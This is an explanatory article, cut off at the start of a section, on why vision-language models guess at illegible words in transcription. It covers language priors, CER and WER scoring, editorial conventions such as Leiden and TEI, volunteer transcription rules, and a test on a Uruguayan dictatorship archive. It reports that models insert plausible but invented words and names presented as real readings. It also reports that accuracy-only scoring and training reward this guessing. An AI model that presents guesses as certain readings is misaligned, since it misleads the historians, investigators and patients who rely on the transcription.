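# Guessing versus marking illegible passages in AI document transcription

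## Why a transcribing model guesses at text it cannot read

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of text into text that a computer can search, copy and count. For decades, people used traditional OCR engines such as the open-source program Tesseract. These engines find the text on the page and recognise it line by line or character by character, with little or no general model of language. Many users now prefer vision-language models (VLMs), which can write about an image or transcribe the text in it. A VLM writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

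VLMs transcribe clean pages very well, but damaged pages are harder. Faded ink, torn paper and camera shake make some words illegible, which here means that nobody could read them from the marks that survive on the page. Scholarly editors mark such a spot with a sign, but a VLM will often put a plausible word there. This is a guess, meaning a reading that rests mainly on context but appears like any other reading, so someone who has only the transcription cannot pick it out.

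Part of the cause lies in how a VLM produces text, and part in how developers score the result.

### From image to text

Tang and Shin (2026), in *Hawkeye*, a paper on reading blurred text, set out the standard design. Software first cuts the image into small patches. An encoder turns the patches into lists of numbers, and a component called the projector converts those lists into visual tokens, which have the same format as the tokens that stand for words. A decoder, which is a language model, then writes the transcription. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, usually takes the likeliest, adds it to the text and starts again. Over a whole transcription this comes to

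P(y | I, q) = P(y₁ | I, q) × P(y₂ | I, q, y₁) × P(y₃ | I, q, y₁, y₂) × …

where I is the image, q the user's instruction, and y₁, y₂, y₃ the output tokens in order. Every factor depends on the image and also on the text already written.

In an invented example, an old household account book has the line "Paid to Marta Holm for two days' washing", but a stain covers all of the first name except the capital M and the final a. A duplicate in another collection shows the name as "Marta", but the model has only the stained copy. The image patches for "Paid", "Holm" and "washing" are sharp, so one token gets nearly all the probability each time. At the stain, the patches fit several words about equally well, so the choice depends on the context. A person's name is likely after "Paid to", and "Maria" is very common among names that start with M and end with a. If "Maria" gets a probability of 0.7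 and "Marta" gets 0.2, the decoder writes "Maria" and continues to the next word.

This pull is called the language prior, the probability a model gives to possible text before it takes the image into account. The prior is often right, which is why VLMs do so well on poor scans. Tang and Shin give the example of a food label, where "Calories" almost always follows "Nutrition Facts". But the decoder has no separate step for leaving a word unread. It can write "[illegible]" only if those tokens are more likely than every plausible word. The transcription also leaves out the probability, so "Maria" looks the same at 0.7 as it would at 0.99 unless the software also reports a confidence score, a number meant to show how likely a reading is to be right.

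A traditional engine handles the stain differently. In the usual pipeline, as Tang and Shin describe it, the engine draws a box around each word and reads each box in isolation, so "Paid to" has no influence on what comes next. Because the engine has little but shapes to use, it may produce something like "Mnr1a". This is no more accurate than "Maria", and by a letter count it is worse, but anyone can see that something went wrong. The warning is accidental and not fully reliable, since a misread shape can also happen to form a real word. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) compared five VLMs with two traditional engines on printed Ancient Greek and Arabic. They found that the VLMs' word substitutions were more often real words than the engines' were, though how much the VLMs' substitutions depended on the image varied by model. Only the VLMs fell into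 endless repetition or switched to the wrong alphabet. The recognition task itself tightly limits the length and alphabet of a traditional engine's output.

If VLMs use a language prior to guess at text they cannot read, they should do best on predictable text and lose their advantage over dedicated OCR when the text makes no sense. *Reading in the Dark with Foveated Event Vision* (2025) reports a result that fits this. OpenAI's GPT-4o made fewer errors than Google's dedicated OCR service on clear images of news articles and well-known sentences, but more on random words and random letters.

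Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, tested the prior more directly. They altered about 5% of the characters in English, Chinese and Korean web text, printed the result as clean single pages and gave 1,455 such documents to 15 systems. In the English pages with scrambled words, they checked how many of each system's mistakes on those words restored the ordinary spelling, such as "problem" for "prbolem". None of the mistakes by Tesseract or docTR, another traditional engine, did so, but 58.63% of the mistakes by olmOCR-2-7B, a VLM specialised for documents, did. Mistakes were fairly rare, with olmOCR getting 4.81% of the scrambled words wrong. Google's Gemini-3-Flash never restored a word in this test, so a VLM need not behave this way.

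The altered words in that study were legible, and the models overrode what was on the page. A stain removes that evidence, so the model's prior has more influence, but the study still offers a look at the mechanism. Lee and colleagues asked one model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to read a single highlighted word and recorded its internal activity. When the letters were out of order, the model gave the word's patches more attention than it gave the normal spelling, about twice as much in one early layer, yet it returned the normal spelling in 4.9% of cases. This happened almost only when scrambling had barely changed the model's internal representation of the word. It never happened when random letters replaced the word, because no familiar word was similar enough. A fluent wrong reading therefore needs a plausible candidate, and there are several for a name that begins with M and ends with a.

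The user's instruction can also push the model to guess. Lee and colleagues used a typical one, which told the model to extract all text and output only the document text. Taken literally, this rules out a note about a stain. *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* reports a related pattern from tests of odd and ambiguous images. Newer and larger VLMs coped better than older ones, but they still often made things up because they tended to follow instructions strictly.

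### One stained word, four responses

A transcriber, human or machine, can do four things with the stained name. The table shows the line that results from each option. The last two columns use the character error rate (CER), the most common score for transcriptions. CER is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the correct text, divided by the length of the correct text. The correct line, in which the name is "Marta", has 40 characters.

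| Response | Resulting line | Edits | CER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silent guess | Paid to Maria Holm for two days' washing | 1 | 2.5% |
| Omission | Paid to Holm for two days' washing | 5 (6 with the lost space) | 12.5% (15%) |
| Tagged reading | Paid to [Maria?] Holm for two days' washing | 4 | 10% |
| Marker | Paid to [illegible] Holm for two days' washing | 11 | 27.5% |

Omission and the marker are both forms of abstention, which means declining to give a reading. When the first name is omitted, nobody would suspect that a word is missing. A marker is a sign that stands for unread text, so the reader can see where the gap is. The tagged reading keeps the guess inside an uncertainty tag, a pair of signs enclosing words that may be wrong. A reader can then use "Maria" as a lead without taking it as established.

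If a mouse had eaten the part of the page with the name on it, the gap would be a lacuna, a place where text has been physically lost. An editor might fill it from the duplicate account book and label the word as supplied, which would be a restoration. The label distinguishes a restoration from a guess, since an editor without a duplicate may rely on context as heavily as any model does.

### What the scoring pays for

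If the correct word is "Marta", character error rate (CER) scores the silent guess "Maria" much better than an honest "[illegible]". The guess needs one substitution, a blank needs five insertions, and "[illegible]" needs eleven edits because it has eleven characters and shares none of them with "Marta".

The result also doesn't depend on how good the guess is. The number of edits between two words is never more than the length of the longer one, so any five-letter guess needs at most five edits, and any name of up to ten letters needs fewer than the marker. Even "Zzzzz" would score better than "[illegible]". A scorer can soften this by removing tags before the count, so that "[Maria?]" needs one edit instead of four, or by treating every marker as a blank. The blank still scores worse than any five-letter guess with one letter in the right place.

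The other common score, the word error rate (WER), counts whole words instead of characters. Under WER, a wrong name, a missing name and a marker each count as one error, so only a guess can avoid the error.

This assumes the correct text used for scoring contains "Marta". If the person who prepared it had worked from the stained copy alone and typed "[illegible]", the marker would score perfectly and "Maria" would count as ten edits. So the score depends on who judged whether the word was readable and which copy they used.

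In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) point out from their work on Uruguayan archives that CER also treats all errors alike, however important, and that replacing one person's name with another's barely changes the score.

A scoring rule that makes room for doubt is easy to write down. Give 1 point for a right reading, 0 for a marker and minus c for a wrong reading. If the chance of being right is p, a guess earns on average

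p − c(1 − p)

and this is more than the marker's 0 only when

p > c / (1 + c).

With c = 1 the threshold is 0.5, and with c = 4 it is 0.8. A model that gives "Maria" a probability of 0.7 should write the name when c = 1 and a marker when c = 4, provided the 0.7 is accurate. With c = 0 the threshold is zero, so any guess with a nonzero chance of being right has a higher expected score than the marker. WER works like the c = 0 case because it counts a marker and a wrong word equally as errors.

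In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) made this argument for language models in general. They compare a model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so the student should never leave a blank. Of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Developers use such scores to choose models, data and training methods, so a method that makes a model abstain more often can appear to make it worse.

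Their account starts earlier, with pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text from a large corpus. Producing only valid statements is harder than telling valid statements from invalid ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate when generating statements is, roughly, at least twice its error rate when used to sort valid statements from invalid ones. A model learns spelling and grammar well because they follow patterns, but one-off facts such as birthdays have no pattern to learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

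That part of the theory applies to the account book, but mainly where the writing is illegible. A model can recover "washing" from half its letters because payments for washing appear in thousands of similar books. But that this household paid a Marta and not a Maria is a one-off fact that probably appears nowhere in the training text. Where the name is legible, the bound hardly matters, since the model can read the name from the image. Where the stain hides the name, the model is in nearly the same position as one completing a sentence about a stranger's birthday.

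Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the incentive to guess on four leading models of 2025, using 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered a question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. This reduced errors for every model, but it also reduced the share of questions answered correctly, so someone choosing by accuracy alone would have rejected the method. The score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 0.71 to 0.61 under right-or-wrong scoring, but rose from 0.43 to 0.52 when each error lost a point.

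They propose stating the penalty in the question so that the model can adjust. This worked only in part. The models abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but when it was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the comparison step, worse than a program that always answered "I don't know." The threshold rule depends on an accurate p, and these models overestimated their chances of being right. They lacked calibration, the match between confidence scores and the share of readings that prove right. Of all the words a calibrated model reads with 0.7 confidence, about 70% should be correct. The questions did not involve images, so the experiment does not show how well VLMs would estimate their chances on a stained page.

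Scores also enter training directly. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, a model produces several outputs for one input, a formula scores them, and training makes the outputs that score better than the others more likely. If the outputs were the four lines in the table and the formula were CER, each round would push the model towards "Maria". *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) attributes guessing on degraded documents to the emphasis on accuracy in current training. The paper uses GRPO too, but with a reward that also gives credit for tags around unreliable words.

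### What a wrong guess and a needless marker cost

The rule does not specify c. Kalai and colleagues note that the harm from an error depends on the setting, with an invented expansion of an acronym doing less harm than an invented capacity limit for a lift. Users rarely state a value for c, so whoever sets up the transcription has to choose one, knowingly or not.

In an archive, a wrong guess puts "Maria Holm" into the search index. A descendant who looks for Marta finds nothing, and a historian who counts the women this household employed may count one who never existed. Neither has a reason to open the scan, because the line looks complete. Karamolegkou and colleagues warn that such readings can pass into digital editions and later scholarship as if they were faithful, and that historical collections often have few other copies to check against. A marker placed over a name that a person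 could have read also hides Marta from the search, but anyone who reaches the line can see the gap and look at the image, so the mistake can be fixed for as long as the scan exists. Checking takes time, and over a million pages it may take more than the archive has. The rule can account for this by subtracting m points for every marker, which lowers the threshold to (c − m)/(1 + c). With c = 4 and m = 1, the threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.6, and "Maria" at 0.7 goes into the transcription. An archive with no staff to follow up its markers might reasonably accept that, though tagging the reading as uncertain would serve it better than inserting it without a note.

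For a pharmacist, the gap between the two errors is much wider. A needless marker on a prescription means a phone call to the doctor and a longer wait for the patient, while a wrong guess at the dose can injure the patient. If a correct reading is worth one saved phone call and a wrong dose is as bad as 99 wasted ones, c is 99 and the model should be more than 99% sure before it writes a number. Context is also least useful for doses. Tang and Shin mention a blurred medicine bottle on which a model can work out the word "Dosage" even when the D and the g are indistinct. Nothing comparable helps with the number that follows, since "5 mg" and "50 mg" are both ordinary doses. But if the model marks the dose unreadable on most prescriptions, the transcription saves the pharmacist few calls.

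Someone who wants only the gist of a menu or a shop sign is better served by guesses. One wrong word among thirty does little damage, and the reader may notice it anyway, whereas a string of needless markers can make the sentence useless. If an error does a quarter as much harm as a correct word does good, the threshold is 0.2, and the model should guess at nearly everything. Tang and Shin have such a user in mind, a person wearing smart glasses who needs the text to start arriving in under a second. But their list of things to read through the glasses also includes medicine bottles, where the wearer needs the pharmacist's threshold for the dose and only the gist of the marketing text. A single threshold for the whole label would make the glasses either guess too freely at the dose or mark far too much of the rest.

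## The Leiden Conventions and other rules for marking damaged text

Editors of ancient inscriptions and papyri had to choose between guessing and leaving a gap long before VLMs existed, and their readers could seldom check the choice. Until the 1920s only large, established excavations could arrange photography, and many editions of papyri printed a transcript without a picture. Readers rarely had a second copy to consult either. *Guidelines for Editing Papyri*, by Fournet, Ast and colleagues, points out that a papyrus is a unique original, unlike a literary work that survives in several manuscripts. So the printed text had to show where the object was damaged and which letters the editor had added.

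For a long time, editors marked damaged text in different ways. According to *Changing the Center of Gravity*, a work on computing in classical studies, large collections such as the *Corpus Inscriptionum Latinarum*, which gathers Latin inscriptions, made the need for common signs clear. In 1931, classical scholars meeting at the University of Leiden in the Netherlands agreed on a set of signs, which they published the next year. Editors still use these Leiden Conventions, with local variations.

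### One damaged line

The invented account book can show how the signs work, although the scholars at Leiden had Greek and Latin in mind. Suppose the line "Paid to Marta Holm for two days' washing" has now suffered four kinds of damage:

- Traces of ink show through the stain on the first name, but nobody can identify a letter between the M and the final a.
- Wear has reduced the o in "Holm" and the o in "two" to a curved stroke that could just as well belong to an e.
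- Damp has blurred "days'", though every letter is still unmistakable.
- The edge of the page has torn off, taking the last three letters of "washing".

An editor who follows Leiden could print this:

> Paid to M...a Họlm for twọ days' wash[ing]

Each dot in "M...a" stands for one letter that has left traces the editor cannot read. A dot under a letter means the letter is unclear. Square brackets enclose text that is no longer on the page, and any letters inside them are a restoration. An editor who preferred not to restore the word would print "wash[...]", and one who could not tell how much text the tear removed would leave the bracket open. An editor who can only estimate the length can give a number. In the *Epigraphic Conventions* of IRT2009, an online edition of inscriptions from Roman Tripolitania, "c. 4" inside the brackets means about four lost characters.

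"M...a" is a much better clue than "[illegible]" for a descendant looking for Marta Holm. It rules out Anna, which starts with the wrong letter, and Martha, which is too long. It correctly leaves both Maria and Marta possible.

Other brackets mark the writer's own abbreviations and mistakes. Round brackets hold the rest of a word the writer abbreviated, angle brackets hold letters the writer left out by mistake, and curly brackets hold letters the writer put in by mistake. "Wash(ing)" would therefore mean that the page is undamaged and the writer wrote only "wash".

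Editors do not always use the same sign for the same kind of damage. For letters that have left unreadable traces, editors of Greek texts and papyri print dots, but recent editions of Latin inscriptions may have plus signs instead, according to *Epigraphic sigla*, Saxa Loquuntur's online list of the signs. Editors were still applying the Leiden system differently after 90 years, which is partly why Fournet, Ast and colleagues wrote the guidelines they presented to the international association of papyrologists in 2022. They also write that an edition should match the papyrus as closely as possible, errors included, but should make sense to someone who is not a papyrologist. No set of signs removes this conflict, so editors move some of the detail into notes below the text.

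### The dot under a letter

The underdot is the Leiden sign closest to a model's confidence score, and it is the hardest to apply. The usual rule is to dot a letter that would be ambiguous without its context. To apply it, the editor has to imagine the damaged letter alone and ask whether it could be a different letter.

A dot shows that the surviving strokes could belong to more than one letter, not that the reading is likely to be wrong. The blurred letters of "days'" get no dots because each can be only one letter. The worn o in "two" gets a dot because it could also be an e, although no sensible reader would doubt the word, since "twe" is not an English word. The worn o in "Holm" gets the same dot, but the risk of error is much higher because Helm is also a surname.

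When an editor follows the rule, a dot shows that the editor identified the letter from context rather than shape, so a dotted letter is like a labelled guess. In the terms used for VLMs, the dot marks a letter that came from the language prior.

Not everyone follows the rule. EpiDoc, a project that sets standards for publishing ancient documents in digital form, notes that a large database of papyri also uses the dot for letters that are damaged, illegible or uncertain in some other way. There, the letters of "days'" could have dots as well. But EpiDoc's general guidelines put ambiguous characters and damaged but readable ones under separate headings. Readers therefore have to know which edition a dot comes from to know what it means.

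Even an editor with a strict definition cannot forget the context after reading it. Someone who has understood "two days' washing" sees an o in the curved stroke and has trouble seeing anything else. The papyrologist Herbert Youtie examined this problem in the 1960s. Youtie (1963) subtitled *The Papyrologist*, an essay on the profession, "Artificer of Fact". Youtie (1966) began *Text and Context in Transcribing Papyri* by asking what an editor means by putting a dot under a letter.

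Youtie found that a dot under a letter can mean at least two things. The surviving ink may not match any known form of the letter the editor has printed, or it may match several letters equally well. From long experience of editions, Youtie concluded that the dot shows only that something about the traces bothered the editor, and that a reader can't tell which problem the editor had in mind or how strong the doubt was.

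Youtie's reason for printing a letter even when its traces are not good enough was that nobody can read a damaged papyrus by shape alone. A transcriber who works letter by letter gets part of the way and then has to form an idea of what the writer meant to say. The transcriber uses that idea to predict a word for the unread part, then checks it against the ink. If the word fits, it becomes the reading; otherwise the transcriber tries another. Each new word can change the sense of the whole text, so the transcriber may have to reread passages that seemed settled. Youtie thought people read everything this way, even a newspaper, only much faster.

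Careful editors and guessing VLMs both combine the image with context, but they differ in two ways. Youtie's transcriber keeps testing earlier words against the papyrus, whereas a standard VLM adds a word and moves on. The editor also uses a sign to mark guesses, which the guessing model does not.

Youtie did not put much trust in the sign, though. If a passage is full of dots, the editor has probably reconstructed the text more than read it. An editor who leaves the dots out is confident, but scholars have often shown such confident readings to be wrong. Confidence doesn't guarantee that a reading is right, because right and wrong readings come from the same mental process and both feel like success when the meaning falls into place.

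Editors also disagree about where the dots should go. Youtie wrote that anyone who compares other people's transcriptions with the originals learns how hard agreement is, and that a person can't even agree with himself "from one day to another". Where transcribers place dots depends partly on their personality. When transcribers disagree about the dots but agree on the words, Youtie would rely on their agreement about the words.

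Youtie gave no figures, so the essay shows that the problem exists but not how large it is. The problem still matters for testing a model's uncertainty tags against human ones. If two experts would mark different letters, or one expert would mark different letters on different days, a model can disagree with the human marks without having made a mistake.

### The same line in TEI

Printed signs have to be few and small. A digital edition has more room, and many editors use the guidelines of the Text Encoding Initiative (TEI), an organisation that maintains a standard for marking up texts in XML. In XML, named tags enclose a stretch of text, and attributes inside the tag add details. The damaged line could look like this:

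```xml
Paid to M<gap reason="illegible" extent="3 letters"/>a
H<unclear reason="worn" cert="medium">o</unclear>lm
for tw<unclear reason="worn" cert="high">o</unclear>
<damage agent="damp">days'</damage>
wash<supplied reason="lost" cert="high">ing</supplied>
```

The choice between the four elements depends on how much the editor can read. In an earlier edition of its guidelines, the Text Encoding Initiative reserved `damage` for text that an editor can read with confidence despite the damage. Partly illegible text goes inside `unclear`. If the text is completely illegible and the editor has nothing to put in its place, they use `gap`. Text taken from another source goes inside `supplied`.

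The attributes record details that the printed signs leave out. `reason` gives the cause of a gap, such as "illegible" or "lost", and `extent` gives its length, which is often an estimate. Queen Mary University of London's guide to manuscript transcription (2017) includes an example from a manuscript in Klosterneuburg, Austria, where the scribe scraped off some writing so thoroughly that no letter is readable. The size of the scraped area still suggests a single word, and the encoding marks it as a gap.

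The `cert` attribute, short for certainty, distinguishes the two worn letters that look alike in print by marking the o in "two" as "high" and the o in "Holm" as "medium". The EpiDoc guidelines also have a heading for ambiguous characters with alternatives offered, so an encoder can give both o and e for the letter in "Holm". A reader would then know that the name is Holm or Helm, which is more useful than knowing that one letter is doubtful.

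TEI also lets an editor record the source of a restoration. If the editor finds the duplicate account book, "art" can replace the gap in "M...a" as supplied text, with an attribute that names the duplicate. An editor who fills the same gap with "ari" because Maria is a common name would have to record a different basis, or none. In print, "M[ari]a" and "M[art]a" would have the same brackets. The papyri database partly solves this problem with a special sign for letters that an earlier editor saw before they disappeared or that an ancient duplicate contains.

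None of this makes the editor's judgement more reliable. "High" is the editor's opinion, and editors don't normally check what share of their "high" readings proved right, so the label has no known calibration. A percentage can mislead even more. The TEI's earlier edition allowed a `degree` attribute on `damage` with values such as "40%", but that number describes how bad the damage is, on whatever scale the editor finds convenient, not the chance of error. Youtie's objection still applies, since two editors who put dots under different letters will also put `unclear` tags around different letters.

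### Rules for volunteers

Archives that ask the public to transcribe millions of pages can't expect everyone to learn XML, so their rules are much shorter. The rules also serve a different purpose.

The US National Archives' *Get Started Transcribing* tells volunteers to type [illegible] for any word they can't make out. They also use square brackets for notes about the document, such as "[stamp in blue ink]". There is no special sign for a word they have read but doubt. The rules are simple because, according to the National Archives' *Transcription Tips*, the transcriptions exist mainly to make documents searchable. Volunteers needn't reproduce the layout, and every word they type improves the search results.

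The tips teach volunteers to read much as Youtie described. In one letter about prices, a word looks like "lowe*t", with one letter unclear. The volunteer should ask what word would fit, arrive at "lowest", and then use its letter shapes to read harder words. A later phrase is read as "ascensions and parachute drops", and the printed letterhead confirms it because the company advertised both. The method is sound, but the volunteer then types "lowest" with no mark, where someone following the Leiden rule might have put a dot under the s.

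Another example is an 1823 ship's manifest listing free people of colour travelling from Baltimore to New Orleans. In the sample transcription, the captain swears an oath before "[illegible] McCulloch", the collector. Readers can search for the surname, but "[illegible]" doesn't indicate the first name's length or any of its letters.

The National Archives also lets volunteers paste in machine-made OCR text and correct it. It warns that this text is far from perfect, especially for handwriting, and that people still have to review it. Reviewers can miss a wrong guess that reads fluently, and the guess then enters the catalogue as part of a transcription that a person has checked.

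The Library of Congress runs a similar programme called By the People. According to the Library's *Introduction* to a tutorial on the data, the programme's conventions include a question mark for text that is illegible or unclear, so the unread first name and the slightly doubtful "Holm" would get the same mark. The programme also uses square brackets for text that the writer deleted, which conflicts with Leiden. "[washing]" means a crossed-out word that is still on the page in a By the People transcription, but a word missing from the page in an edition of a papyrus.

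Volunteers on the same platform may get slightly more detailed instructions. Douglass Day (2025), an annual transcription event, asked its volunteers to type "[?]" for an unreadable word and to keep any letters they could read, as in "[a?????]".

By the People requires at least two volunteers to agree on a page before it counts as complete, in addition to using marks for uncertain text. Van Hyning, Algee and colleagues (2022) describe this rule in *By the People Crowdsourcing Datasets from the Library of Congress* and report a check of one result, a Civil War soldier's diary and letter. A specialist compared all 90 images with the volunteers' text and found 703 wrong characters out of 152,017, or 0.46%. This low error rate covers only the legible text, because the specialist left out passages so damaged or ambiguous that neither volunteers nor staff could give a definitive reading. It therefore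 cannot show whether the volunteers put their question marks in the right places. The two-volunteer rule also failed to prevent an unmarked omission, since 281 of the 703 errors came from one page that nobody had transcribed, although its status was "Complete".

Some smaller institutions make more distinctions. The Massachusetts Historical Society's *Full Transcription Guidelines and Tips for Volunteer Transcribers* distinguish a doubtful reading, such as "[Foster?]", from illegible text. The Swem Library at the College of William & Mary asks for "[?]" for an unreadable word and something like "[tho...?]" for a partly readable one, and it treats missing text separately.

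By contrast, the American Philosophical Society, a learned society in Philadelphia, tells its staff and interns not to mark uncertain readings. Its transcriptions are used to train handwriting recognition models, and according to its *Transcription Conventions and Guidelines*, last changed in April 2025, models in training cannot accommodate uncertainty. Staff and interns should type their best guess and record the problem in a separate log for a supervisor. Other transcribers who are stuck can put curly brackets around the passage, and the supervisor may then exclude it from training. If text is truly illegible, for example because of damage, transcribers type one underscore for each missing character.

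For the society, this is a practical way to get clean training data, and the log records the doubtful readings for its own staff. But the model isn't trained on the log. Its training text includes hard words that a person half read and half guessed, typed no differently from the easy ones, so it has no examples of doubtful words marked as doubtful. The projects KIE-HVQA and Blur-OCR later tried to supply such examples.

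The table compares the three sets of practical rules with Leiden and TEI. A dash means that the rules cited here include no sign for that case.

| What the transcriber faces | Leiden | TEI | National Archives | Library of Congress | American Philosophical Society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damaged but unmistakable letter | – | `damage` | – | – | – |
| Letter readable only from context | dot underneath | `unclear` | – | ? | staff guess, with a note in the log |
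| Traces of ink that nobody can read | one dot per letter | `gap`, illegible | [illegible] | ? | `[__]` |
| Lost text, not restored | dots in square brackets | `gap`, lost | no separate sign | no separate sign | `[__]` |
| Lost text, restored | letters in square brackets | `supplied` | – | – | – |
| Length of the unread text | number of dots | `extent` | – | – | number of underscores |
| How sure the transcriber was | – | `cert` | – | – | – |

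The main thing the volunteer schemes fail to record is whether a reading is confident or doubtful. The National Archives lets volunteers enter only a word or "[illegible]", so they have to decide how doubtful a reading must be before they use the marker. The instruction to use their best judgement allows one person to type "Maria" where another types "[illegible]". The Library of Congress has a sign for doubt, but the sign doesn't distinguish a word with one unclear letter from a word nobody could read. These losses aren't serious for search, but they are for a historian who wants to know whether the laundress was called Marta.

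The lack of signs for restored text matters less here than it would in an edition of an inscription, because volunteers are asked to type what they see, not to fill gaps. But a volunteer who completes a torn word because its ending is obvious has restored text, and under these rules the completed word looks like any other.

### When the marks get lost

A mark is useful only if it reaches the reader, and ordinary uses of a text tend to remove it. Search software has to ignore the dot so that "Holm" finds "Họlm", and the brackets so that "washing" finds "wash[ing]". A TEI file keeps the original tags, but search results may show only the plain words, and anyone who copies those words into a spreadsheet loses the tags.

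A search index that ignores uncertainty marks presents doubtful readings as certain, but a word count can leave them out altogether. The Library of Congress tutorial contains code that finds the most common words in the papers of women's suffrage campaigners. Before counting, the code removes every word with the question mark that volunteers use for incomplete readings. This is reasonable, and it probably makes little difference to a list of the five most common words. It could matter a lot in a count of personal names, which are more likely to have a question mark because they are hard to guess from context.

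Translation also removes marks. Fournet and colleagues illustrate their guidelines with an invented tax receipt on papyrus. On its back, the Greek for "of Cornelius" has nine letters, but only the lambda is on the papyrus. The editor has restored five lost letters in square brackets and added three more in round brackets to expand an abbreviation. The English translation has "of Cornelius" without brackets. The restoration is safe, because the father's name survives beside it and the front of the sheet names the same man in full. But someone reading only the English cannot tell that the editor inferred most of the name.

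Many restorations are less safe, and historians have used them as though they were part of the surviving text. The ancient historian Ernst Badian complained about this in his essay *History from "Square Brackets"*. Suppose the tear in the account book had removed the whole first name, and the editor printed "[Maria] Holm" because Maria was the most common name in the district. A historian who later counts the names of laundresses there finds one more Maria. The count now seems to support the editor's belief that the name was common, and the next editor with a missing name has slightly more reason to choose Maria again. Programs that restore inscriptions, such as Aeneas, can propose many more restorations like this.

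Youtie would have held the historian responsible along with the editor. He argued in the 1966 essay that an edition is only evidence of what is written on the papyrus, and that a scholar who accepts its text as fit for use becomes as responsible for it as the person who made it. A historian reading the printed edition can see the brackets around "[Maria]" and leave her out of the count, but one working from a list of names exported from a search index would first have to suspect that something was missing.

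## The Berrutti archive: models instructed to mark unreadable text

The Berrutti Archive is a microfilm collection of more than 3 million pages, mostly from Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Historians and human rights investigators use such archives to reconstruct what the state did and to identify its victims. Most of the pages are typewritten reports by government agencies, often with handwritten notes. Readers look mainly for names and dates, which are hard to guess from context.

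Gardella and colleagues used documents from this archive to compare VLMs with traditional engines. They told the VLMs to type a marker for text they couldn't read, much as the US National Archives tells its volunteers to do. Their test set has 175 page images that Uruguay's national human rights institution cleared for release. The scans are black and white with no greys, so a faint stroke is either fully black or missing, and dirt on the film looks as black as the letters.

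The researchers tested four traditional engines, ten VLMs specialised in documents and three general VLMs. They ran one of the general models, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, both with and without its reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering. All 17 systems are open-source and ran on the researchers' own machines, because the archive is too sensitive to send to an outside company.

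If a system accepted free-form instructions, the researchers asked it for plain text in reading order, with the original spelling, accents and abbreviations. The prompt ended: "Do not invent missing text. Use [ilegible] only for unreadable text." "Ilegible" is Spanish for "illegible".

This prompt contains warnings against inventing words and against marking readable words as unreadable, but it doesn't specify how uncertain a model must be before it uses the marker. It also has no tag for uncertain readings, so a model that gives "Maria" a probability of 0.7 has to either write the name as if it were certain or mark it unreadable.

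### Good medians and bad means

The table shows some of the error rates.

| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER | Median WER | Mean WER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning mode | general VLM | 1.72% | 11.17% | 5.01% | 15.12% |
| Qwen 3.6 | general VLM | 2.01% | 9.19% | 5.54% | 18.58% |
| Surya-OCR | specialised VLM | 4.00% | 8.87% | 11.38% | 19.13% |
| DeepSeek-OCR2 | specialised VLM | 6.20% | 22.45% | 16.14% | 43.65% |
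| docTR | traditional engine | 5.74% | 10.23% | 25.15% | 31.43% |
| Tesseract | traditional engine | 11.86% | 20.92% | 29.63% | 41.21% |

On a typical page, the best VLMs were by far the most accurate. Qwen in reasoning mode had a median CER of 1.72%, against 11.86% for Tesseract. But Qwen's mean CER was 11.17%, slightly worse than docTR's, because it did very badly on a few pages. Every extra character counts as an error, so a model that gets stuck repeating a phrase can have a CER far above 100%. If Qwen had a CER of 1.72% on 165 pages and 167% on the other ten, its mean would be about 11.2%. Gardella and colleagues found loops like this, often where the page had a long row of dots, as well as transcriptions that skipped large parts of the page.

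Anyone who opens such a transcription can see that it has failed. An invented word is much harder to notice, and on a page of 2,000 characters, replacing one five-letter name with another adds at most 0.25 percentage points to the CER. Qwen's median of 1.72% is therefore a good measure of how well it reads legible typescript but a very poor measure of how it handles unreadable text. Using the marker may even have raised the CER, depending on what the reference transcription has at unreadable spots.

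### A region with nothing to read

Gardella and colleagues compared several VLMs' transcriptions of one badly degraded region, which the researchers judged to contain no recoverable text. Most of the models wrote plausible words instead of marking it as unreadable, and the words differed from model to model.

The models' disagreement is the best evidence that these words were guesses. They all had the same image, so their readings should have overlapped if they had picked up faint traces of letters that the researchers missed. Each model's words more likely came from its own language prior. This fits Surya's output elsewhere in the archive, where it often turned ambiguous Spanish words into English ones.

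Agreement between models would prove much less than disagreement, because models that learned from similar text can share a prior. Five models could all write "Maria" for the stained name in the account book without any having read it. An archive that ran two VLMs and marked every word on which they differed would catch inventions like those in the degraded region but miss any that both models shared. A traditional engine might work better as the second system, since it has little or no language prior. The researchers similarly suggest combining systems because engines and VLMs may fail in different places, though they say this needs more testing.

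It isn't clear why the instruction failed. To choose the marker over a plausible word, the model has to recognize that the black specks in the image aren't damaged letters. *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* reports a test of a similar instruction in image classification. Telling models to abstain when unsure worked almost perfectly in several settings with everyday photographs. It did not work for sorting galaxies by shape, because the models lacked the specialist knowledge to judge their own uncertainty. Models may have the same difficulty with ruined microfilm.

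The Berrutti finding is qualitative. There is no count behind "most" of the models, and no figure for how often any model used the marker across the 175 pages or how often it was right to. Some models may have marked many other spots correctly. The test didn't include runs of the same models without the instruction, so the instruction may have reduced guessing without ending it. Systems with a fixed prompt never received the instruction, so their inventions aren't evidence of whether it works. The test also didn't include any commercial models. The example does show that an archive can't take the absence of a marker as a sign that there was something to read.

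Some of the worst errors occurred in readable text, which the instruction to mark unreadable passages didn't cover. In lists of names, VLMs added people who were not on the page, even where the text was clear. They also replaced one person or country with another, usually in legible passages. In the files of a dictatorship, an added name could lead an investigator to believe that an agency had recorded someone it never mentioned.

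### Prompts without a marker

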